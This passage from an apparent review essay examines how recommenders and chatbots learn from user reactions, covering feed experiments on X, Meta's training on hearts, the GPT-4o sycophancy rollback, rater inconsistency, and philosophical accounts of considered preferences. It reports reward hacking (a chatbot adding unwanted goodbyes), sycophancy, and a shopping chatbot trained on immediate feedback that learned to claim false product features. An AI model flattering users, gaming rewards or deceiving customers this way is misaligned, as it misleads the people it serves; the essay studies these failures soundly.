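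| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants knew that if they turned down the recommended article, they would get one picked at random from ten. In the ideal-preference group, 60% turned it down. Everyone had to read the recommended article anyway, so the later ratings include people who would not have opened it. Khambatta and colleagues found that the main results did not differ significantly between people who had chosen the recommended article and people who had not.

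A team would therefore recommend the scandal if it looked at clicks or enjoyment, but the finance tips if it asked whether people felt better off. Participants in the ideal-preference group also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service, although no one had to pay.

The ratings may be too favorable. A person who has just read about pensions might say it did them good because that is the respectable answer, and nobody checked whether readers saved more money. Readers also said they were slightly more willing to use the service again, but they said so after one article, which is weak evidence of what they would open when tired in the evening.

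People's choice of feed on X is also weak evidence of what they value. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users in 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* and found that 76% had the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so many of the 76% may never have chosen it.

A platform can follow people's survey answers without losing users. In the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported on, the platforms' experts agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving politically hostile posts down Twitter feeds did not reduce liking and sharing. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict. A company that earns money from advertising also may not want to give up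 any time people spend on the site.

### When the feed changes the reader

A recommender may also change the preferences it is learning. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain that a system that maximizes engagement over a long period can gain by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. A taste might be easier to satisfy because the platform has more content for it.

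Suppose someone watches 10 minutes of woodworking videos a day, while football fans watch 30 minutes of football. If shown football instead, this person would watch only 5 minutes a day at first, but would become a fan after 20 days. A system that maximizes each day's viewing shows woodworking, for a total of 1,000 minutes over 100 days. A system that plans for the whole period shows football and gets 20 × 5 + 80 × 30 = 2,500 minutes, with its total catching up to the woodworking total on day 25. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting more football fans, and by the end the viewer's clicks accurately reflect a love of football.

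Carroll and colleagues tested this idea on simulated users. A recommender that planned ahead drove users' tastes towards a single point, and one that optimized only for the next reaction did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

To detect such shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose judging what people watched by the tastes those people would have developed without the recommender, using random recommendations as an approximation. If the woodworker's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, the 30 minutes of football would count as only 5. The measure would also flag welcome changes, such as when someone is glad to have discovered football, so they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm.

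The simulated users changed their tastes according to rules taken from earlier research, so the results show how a recommender could change people but not how often it does. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change detectably.

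Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and 11.7% of those who switched to it followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who turned the algorithm off tended to keep following the accounts they had found through it.

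The two halves of the experiment involved different kinds of people, because most of those on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They may have reacted to the algorithm more strongly than other users would have. We also can't tell from the experiment whether X's algorithm promoted conservative content because changing people's views made them easier to engage, as in the football example. It may just have promoted posts that were already drawing reactions, with the change in views as a side effect.

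Even a side effect of this kind makes people's later choices harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed to represent people's own decisions about whom to follow, but they acknowledge that the algorithm gradually shapes those decisions too. If someone follows an activist they discovered through the algorithm, that activist's posts will then appear in their chronological feed. A company that counts this follow as evidence of what the person wanted all along is partly measuring the effect of its own earlier recommendations.

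## Language models trained on user reactions

A recommender can only choose among posts already written, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes what a model writes. At the clinic, RLHF would mean using the waiting-room votes to adjust the developer's LLM so that its next twenty apps all resembled the winner. RLHF has mostly used the reactions of paid raters, but some companies now also train their chatbots on hearts and thumbs from ordinary users.

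### From a heart to a training signal

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press on a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to train the chatbot.

The team first had to choose a reaction to count that was common enough, clearly positive and connected with long-term satisfaction, so they checked which new users were still active in their second week. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The hearts may not have caused anyone to stay, since people who already like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to come back.

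Next, the team assembled a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation and a label of 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. A reply that solved someone's problem got the same 0 as a useless one unless the person pressed the heart. Because hearts are rare, the team added enough replies with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. They then trained a reward model on this data to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. The model scores a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

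In the last step, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training moved the chatbot towards the highest-scoring reply. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. Two more reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored the replies for helpfulness and safety. The team gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions with different weights on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts per version.

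| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain could be anywhere from under 1% to 19%.

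The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model therefore scored replies higher for containing a goodbye, and the strongest version began ending conversations that weren't over. When one person typed gibberish, it replied with a warm goodbye, and did so again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

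Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts, though. Even if adding "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, raising the share of replies that contain it from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

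A repeated goodbye is an obvious fault, but it is much harder to tell whether the extra cheerfulness was good for people. It could have comforted a lonely person or made a wrong answer more pleasant to read. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The live test compared hearts, not return visits, so it doesn't show whether the cheerful versions kept more users.

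### Users in place of annotators

In ordinary RLHF, annotators compare replies according to a company's written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that this optimizes preferences that researchers define, while the people who use the chatbot have different goals, circumstances and values. They want companies to move from "human feedback" to "user feedback". The argument is somewhat persuasive, because an annotator who rates advice about a stranger's sick parent doesn't have to act on it, and may prefer a thorough reply when the stranger needed a short one.

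Meta still had to choose hearts over thumbs, return visits and the other available reactions, and Han and colleagues say that this choice often begins with "vibes". The hearts also come from a small and unusual share of conversations. If people rarely give a heart to a correct tax calculation, training on hearts will do little to improve the chatbot for people who use it for tax.

Meta also kept using its annotators' judgements, which had more than three times the weight of users' hearts even in the version that weighted hearts most heavily. One reason was that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes penalised refusals that the company wanted to keep. The team tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped very little, so they relied on the annotators' safety scores instead.

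This makes the 16% fall in helpfulness hard to interpret. The score predicts what annotators would find helpful, so it could have fallen because the chatbot got worse or because users and annotators want different things. The unwanted goodbyes suggest that the chatbot got worse in some respects. If users and annotators disagree, the data can't show whose preferences should prevail, and that question is partly philosophical.

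### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

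OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

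A small change in weight can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. At 35%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

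Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, and the small number of users in it seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on such ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

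Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update that users liked. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But none of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, so the company never checked the update against this part of its own specification, a step NASA would call verification. The episode is therefore better evidence for testing against written requirements than for merely having them.

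Reactions from a larger group of people, using the model for their own purposes, also helped to expose the fault that the small A/B test had missed. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

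OpenAI is the only source for most of this, and it gives no figures for how much users liked the new version or how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. It also calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Both posts date from within days of the rollback, so they show what OpenAI intended but not whether it followed through.

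Developers have moved some way towards training language models on written requirements. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often use artificial examples generated from a specification or "constitution", a document of principles for the model, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

### Replies that people approve of

Models other than GPT-4o are sycophantic too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models described them as not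 at fault in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then tested what such replies do to people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that tended to endorse their actions or to one that did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented disputes, had similar results.

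A company that ran this as an A/B test would choose the sycophantic model. Counting return visits, as Bing did, might not change that choice, because people said they would return to the sycophantic model more readily, though nobody observed whether they did.

It is less clear that the flattery worked against these people's considered goals. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured people's intentions just after the conversation. The researchers could have found out whether flattery had misled them by asking months later whether they were happy with how they had handled the dispute.

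Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of such regret in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They focused on conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead a person to believe something false, let the AI make their moral judgements or hand over personal decisions. For example, some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

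Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. To see how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI system classified each conversation so the researchers didn't have to read private messages.

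For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when people had actually come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted or made a judgement against their own values. One explanation is that people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, whereas people who have adopted a conspiracy theory don't. But part of the difference comes from the method, because the classifier often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, and people who complain about a conversation seldom give it a thumbs-up.

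The high approval may have other explanations. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not different replies to the same person, and each rating covers a whole conversation. People who ask for personal help may be more grateful than people who ask for code, although the researchers found the same pattern within every subject area. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may also be getting exactly what they want. The researchers acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

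They also tested whether a reward model would encourage these replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and picked the one that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Picking the highest-scoring replies hardly changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it seems to have been more neutral than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be, but it didn't discourage disempowering replies.

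It is also hard to tell from the rated conversations whether chatbots are improving. The share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The models may have changed, the people who leave ratings may have changed, or both. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will press thumbs-down over a wrong answer, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

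### Whether a rating measures a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a rating often doesn't tell us what someone preferred, even at that moment. The discussion so far has assumed that it does. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two public collections of ratings.

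Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In one exchange, someone typed "Hello" and the AI greeted them and offered to help. A rater who saw it three times scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 once and 15 another time. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes and 14 were preferences constructed on the spot. They had left out consistent ratings, so these proportions describe only the inconsistent ones. The raters may also have been reacting to the rest of the conversation, which could differ even when the exchange was the same.

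The second collection comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version, but about 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Because there were only three pairs, these percentages could easily differ for other requests.

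For 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent raters reportedly reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. If so, a company's idea of what the public considers harmful would depend heavily on which raters it trusted. There are several reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues use "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. A rater who gives 90 to a request for someone else's password and 10 to a question about protecting their own will look inconsistent on privacy, although both ratings are sensible. Giving every privacy request 95 would look consistent. This may also help explain why the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, since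 ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

The 18.6% is also hard to match with the detailed results. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts. Panels of the more consistent raters disagreed with panels drawn from all raters on 17 requests, and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. The total, 28, would be 18.7% of 150 requests. If the 18.6% comes from adding the two, removing the less consistent raters alone changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

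Five raters is also a very small panel. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, most of a random panel of five will disagree 41% of the time, even if every rater has a firm opinion. *PluriHarms* is also limited because its raters judged people's requests, not an AI's replies. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

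Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters by adapting a choice-blindness experiment that had used photographs. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. After half of the choices, they explained their decision on a page that usually showed only the reply they had picked. Four times per person, the page instead showed the one they had rejected.

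Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. In one case, a participant chose a reply that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a different reply that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

In 34.5% of the swaps, these raters' explanation fitted the reply they had originally picked, so they seem to have remembered something about it without noticing the switch, and may not have chosen at random. Another 35.5% of the explanations were too vague to match either reply, and 21% clearly described the reply they had not picked. Some raters may also have noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps afterwards.

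The swap also came after people had chosen. In ordinary RLHF, nobody would swap the replies, and the company would already have recorded the reply the person chose. As with the photographs, failing to notice a swap therefore casts more doubt on people's explanations than on their choices. A better reason to doubt the choices is that these people agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

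A company might not notice if many of its labels were wrong. Wu trained reward models on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. When he reversed 10%, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point. When he reversed half, the labels contained no information about which reply was better. Using that reward model to choose the best of 64 replies was no better than choosing at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the score it gave the chosen reply still rose steadily as the number of replies increased, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the replies were improving.

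Experiments that reverse labels at random probably understate the harm done by wrong labels. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs in which the two replies were closest, the reward model almost lost its ability to separate good replies from bad. Reversing the 30% with the clearest difference did far less damage. People are presumably least certain about the close pairs, which are also the pairs where a reward model has the most to learn from people's labels.

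### Feedback after the consequences

A person can have a firm preference, report it accurately and still be wrong about what will happen next. To address this, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people give feedback only after learning how a decision turned out.

They tested the idea in a simulated shop. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution at the lowest price, and can choose among three models or buy nothing. Only the shop's chatbot can see the full list of features, so the customer has to ask. Buying a television without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying one with 8K is worth the lowest price of any 8K model divided by the price paid. If the 8K models cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first is worth 1 and buying the second is worth 0.77.

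Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the outcome is worth 0. A dishonest chatbot claims the cheapest model has 8K, and the customer, who is 90% sure this is true, buys it. Before the television arrives, the customer expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and so prefers the dishonest chatbot. Once the customer learns the truth, the purchase is worth −1 and the customer prefers the honest one. Training therefore rewards the lie if the customer gives feedback before the television arrives, but punishes it if the customer gives feedback after learning the truth.

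Real customers would have to make bad purchases to give feedback on how those purchases turned out, so Liang and colleagues used simulated ones. A large language model played a customer who talked to chatbots from two shops, made purchasing decisions and then said which shop had given better service. In one version of the training, the simulated customer judged the shops straight after the conversations, while in the other it first learned whether its purchases had the required feature. That outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot could not improve its score by raising false hopes.

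As the first kind of training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose, but the real value of their decisions fell below zero. The chatbot had begun to claim that products had features they lacked. When customers gave feedback after the outcome, both satisfaction and real value rose.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

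| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost identical ratings at first, and a difference appeared only after they learned what they had bought. A company that asked customers for ratings only at the end of each conversation would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot.

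The purchases were imaginary and the whole study took about five minutes, so the second rating reflects one more fact rather than experience of owning a television. The researchers also told people what to want, so what they call hindsight is a check against a stated requirement and would not reveal that the requirement was a mistake. Someone who insisted on 8K and got it would give a high rating in this experiment, even if a month of real use would have shown them that they couldn't see the difference.

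The method also needs a believable way to simulate outcomes. This is easy when a table lists every product's features, but Liang and colleagues accept that longer, more complicated chains of events would need better simulation. Errors in the simulation could train the chatbot to give bad advice, though they would not create an incentive to deceive people.

Some services could do without a simulation. A chatbot that helps the clinic's patients choose an appointment could ask them on the day whether the time suited them, and the clinic could see who turned up. Advice about a quarrel is much harder to judge this way. A simulation would have to predict how the other person would respond to an apology, and someone who never apologised may never learn whether the prediction was right.

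## Whose preferences should count: philosophical positions

Suppose a patient groans at every reminder but is glad afterwards to have had it. Even if the clinic could follow every patient for years and record everything each app did for them, it would still have to decide which reaction should guide the design. Some philosophers and economists look for something underlying people's choices that has more authority than the choices themselves, while others distrust anyone who claims to have found it.

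### What a person would want with full information

On an *informed-desire account*, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt gave an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts, with nobody praising, scolding or rewarding them. A patient's dislike of the confirmation screen would count only if it survived picturing the seconds the screen takes, the missed scan and the two-month wait for another.

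In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, an unwell traveller who craves milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton distinguishes the two versions because they need different things. A patient who always knew the date of her next appointment would not need reminders, but she would want her forgetful actual self to get them.

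These accounts explain how people can be wrong about their own good without replacing their values with anyone else's. But David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that picturing the same facts differently can change what a person wants. The clinic could tell patients that one in ten people misses an appointment or that nine in ten attend. If the two wordings leave patients wanting different apps, then even fully informed preferences depend on how the facts are presented.

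David Sobel raised another difficulty in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Full information seems to include knowing what it is like to live with each option, but one experience can change how another feels. Someone who has used an effortless app for a year can no longer find out how a clumsier one feels to a person who has known nothing else.

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) looks for authority in a person's attitude to their own desires. A *second-order desire* is a desire about a desire, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt is most interested in which desire a person wants to act on. He compares an addict who hates the craving and wants to resist it with an addict who is glad to have it. Both take the drug, so their recorded behaviour is the same, but only the first is acting against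 their own will. Counting views on a video feed likewise doesn't distinguish a contented viewer from one who wishes they could stop.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies this idea to recommenders. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. One author, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recipe site that learned only the dislike would stop suggesting mushrooms, making that change in taste less likely. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell users what it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and ask whether they accept it. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy.

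Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. If a man wants to want less cake only because an advertisement shamed him, it may be this wish, rather than his desire for cake, that isn't really his own. Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question about that desire. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, accept that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong desire. People also don't always wish to lose their guilty pleasures. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could shape people's meta-preferences, and so make its influence look like something they had agreed to.

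### When the order of a list flips the choice

Economists have tried to avoid such questions by relying on choices alone. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose respecting a person's choices wherever they agree with one another. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not matter to someone judging the person's welfare. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

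Suppose a patient sees three apps, called Confirm, Form and Tap, in lists ordered from A to Z or from Z to A. The table shows what she picks.

| Apps in the list | A to Z | Z to A |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm, Tap | Confirm | Tap |
| Confirm, Form | Confirm | Confirm |
| Form, Tap | Tap | Tap |
| Confirm, Form, Tap | Confirm | Tap |

She never picks Form when another app is available, so Confirm and Tap both rank above it. Her choice between Confirm and Tap depends on which comes first, so the method doesn't rank them. The clinic can justify dropping Form, but it doesn't learn which of the other two to buy. Further testing under this rule can only remove rankings, since a new display could produce an exception to an existing ranking but can't restore one already lost.

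Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular and never place another option above the one the person chose from the same set. They accept the remaining ambiguity to avoid overruling anyone. In one of their examples, a shopper who is free to take nothing picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing from a display of thirty. Perhaps he prefers no jam, or perhaps the larger display overwhelmed him. The method allows both explanations because his choices support both.

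To get more rankings, an analyst can discard choices that people made when something impaired their attention or reasoning. If a nurse had called the patient away from every A-to-Z list before she reached the end, the clinic could ignore those sessions, and Tap would win. But whoever decides which sessions to discard may then determine the winner.

Someone also has to decide which features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature is part of the experience of having the option or part of the act of choosing it. A patient sees an app's colour every day, so colour is part of the experience. The app's place in the list no longer matters once the clinic has bought it, so it is ancillary. The test works less well for a brand name, which might affect both the choice and how much the patient trusts the app afterwards.

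### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Many behavioural economists go further than Bernheim and Rangel and treat inconsistent choices as errors that hide a consistent preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that no such preference need exist. They describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Nothing about this apparently irrational gap shows which price is the mistake.

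Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may still not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent. Correcting all of Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display, and a cafeteria manager would have no "true" preference to serve.

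A case from the history of decision theory suggests what reflection does instead. Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Under his own theory, a person multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and picks the larger total. If V is the value of $500,000, W is the value of $2.5 million and nothing is worth 0, his preferences imply

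V > 0.10W + 0.89V, so 0.11V > 0.10W

and

0.10W > 0.11V,

which can't both be true. Savage redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, thought again and switched to the 11% chance of $500,000, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but also no proof that he had changed the right answer. He could have become consistent by giving up the certain $500,000 instead. If patients' considered goals form in this way, a clinic that helps them reflect is partly helping to make the goals it later reports.

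The argument allows for ordinary mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because everyone agrees on the ranking of the prices. A patient who wants Tuesday but taps Thursday because the buttons are too close together makes a similar mistake. We also don't need to assume a hidden chooser to say that a patient is acting against her own aims if she cares about her health, knows that missed scans are dangerous and regrets every one she misses. The critique is strongest when the rest of what a person does and values could support either choice, as it may for patients who value both speed and reminders.

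The manager still has to buy something, and could average the votes over both list orders to get a winner. Infante and colleagues don't object to tidying inconsistent data for a practical purpose, but they do object to presenting the result as what people wanted all along.

### Valuing the chance to choose

Robert Sugden's alternative in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) does not use preferences as the standard. He argues that it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might want, even if their wants are inconsistent. On this view, the clinic would offer both apps and let patients switch whenever they liked. A patient who wanted reminders in March but not in April would get both wishes, without anyone having to decide which was the real one.

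On this view, the supplier is also wrong to show patients only apps with too many reminders, because adding an app with fewer would give them more opportunity. The clinic could know this without measuring how many reminders any patient would ideally want.

The criterion is less helpful when options cost money. In its simplest form, it ranks one set of options above another only if the first contains everything in the second plus more. A clinic that can afford only two of twenty apps has to choose between pairs that this version can't rank, because no pair contains another. The clinic must also choose the default settings for patients. And some people have good reason to want fewer options, like the party guest who hopes the host will take the potato chips away. Sugden can reply that such a guest should be free to ask for this, but a guest who is still eating might not ask.

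### When the impulse is right

In the two-system model of the user, only the reflective system's judgement counted as the person's own. Bernheim and Rangel mention the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. They conclude that choices can't show which view is right. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing the usual conditions for an ideal preference, such as calm, full information and plenty of time, is itself a preference about which states of mind to trust. Some people feel most themselves when they are moved or excited.

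Infante and colleagues add a reason from psychology to doubt that the reflective system could replace the automatic one. Automatic thinking evolved first, and deliberate thinking may have developed mainly to help it with difficult problems, so deliberate thinking might not be able to produce a complete set of goals by itself.

Suppose a patient opens a clinic's app, sees the message "You have missed 2 appointments," feels a stab of shame and wants to close it. After thinking it over, she says the message is fair and she should put up with it. But she will feel the shame every time she opens the app, so her first reaction is evidence of what living with the message would be like, which her considered verdict leaves out. Her reaction to the extra tap on the confirmation screen is much weaker evidence, because the main benefit of that tap comes weeks later. An impulse therefore deserves more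 weight when it concerns a feeling that will recur than when it concerns consequences the person can't yet see.

Designers can also use the phrase "considered goal" as an excuse. Nobody can observe what a patient would want after ideal reflection, so somebody has to estimate it, and the clinic has its own reasons for wanting fewer missed appointments. A manager who overrides the vote because "on reflection, patients would want reminders" may be right, but the claim is suspiciously convenient. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised using choice architecture to steer people gently, say that it should make people better off as judged by themselves. Infante and colleagues reply that Sunstein and Thaler never explain how a planner could reconstruct those judgements when people's choices depend on how the options are displayed.

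The clinic could guard against this by stating the supposed goal openly, letting patients reject it, and saying in advance what evidence would show it was wrong. A patient who still wants the reminders off after using them for three months would then make the final decision. This safeguard is weaker if the app has been persuading her to agree during those months.

### Three jobs for a tester

When patients disagree, the clinic has to know what it is asking them for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who rate AI output. They may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide *evidence* about facts, including what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide, as representatives of the wider public.

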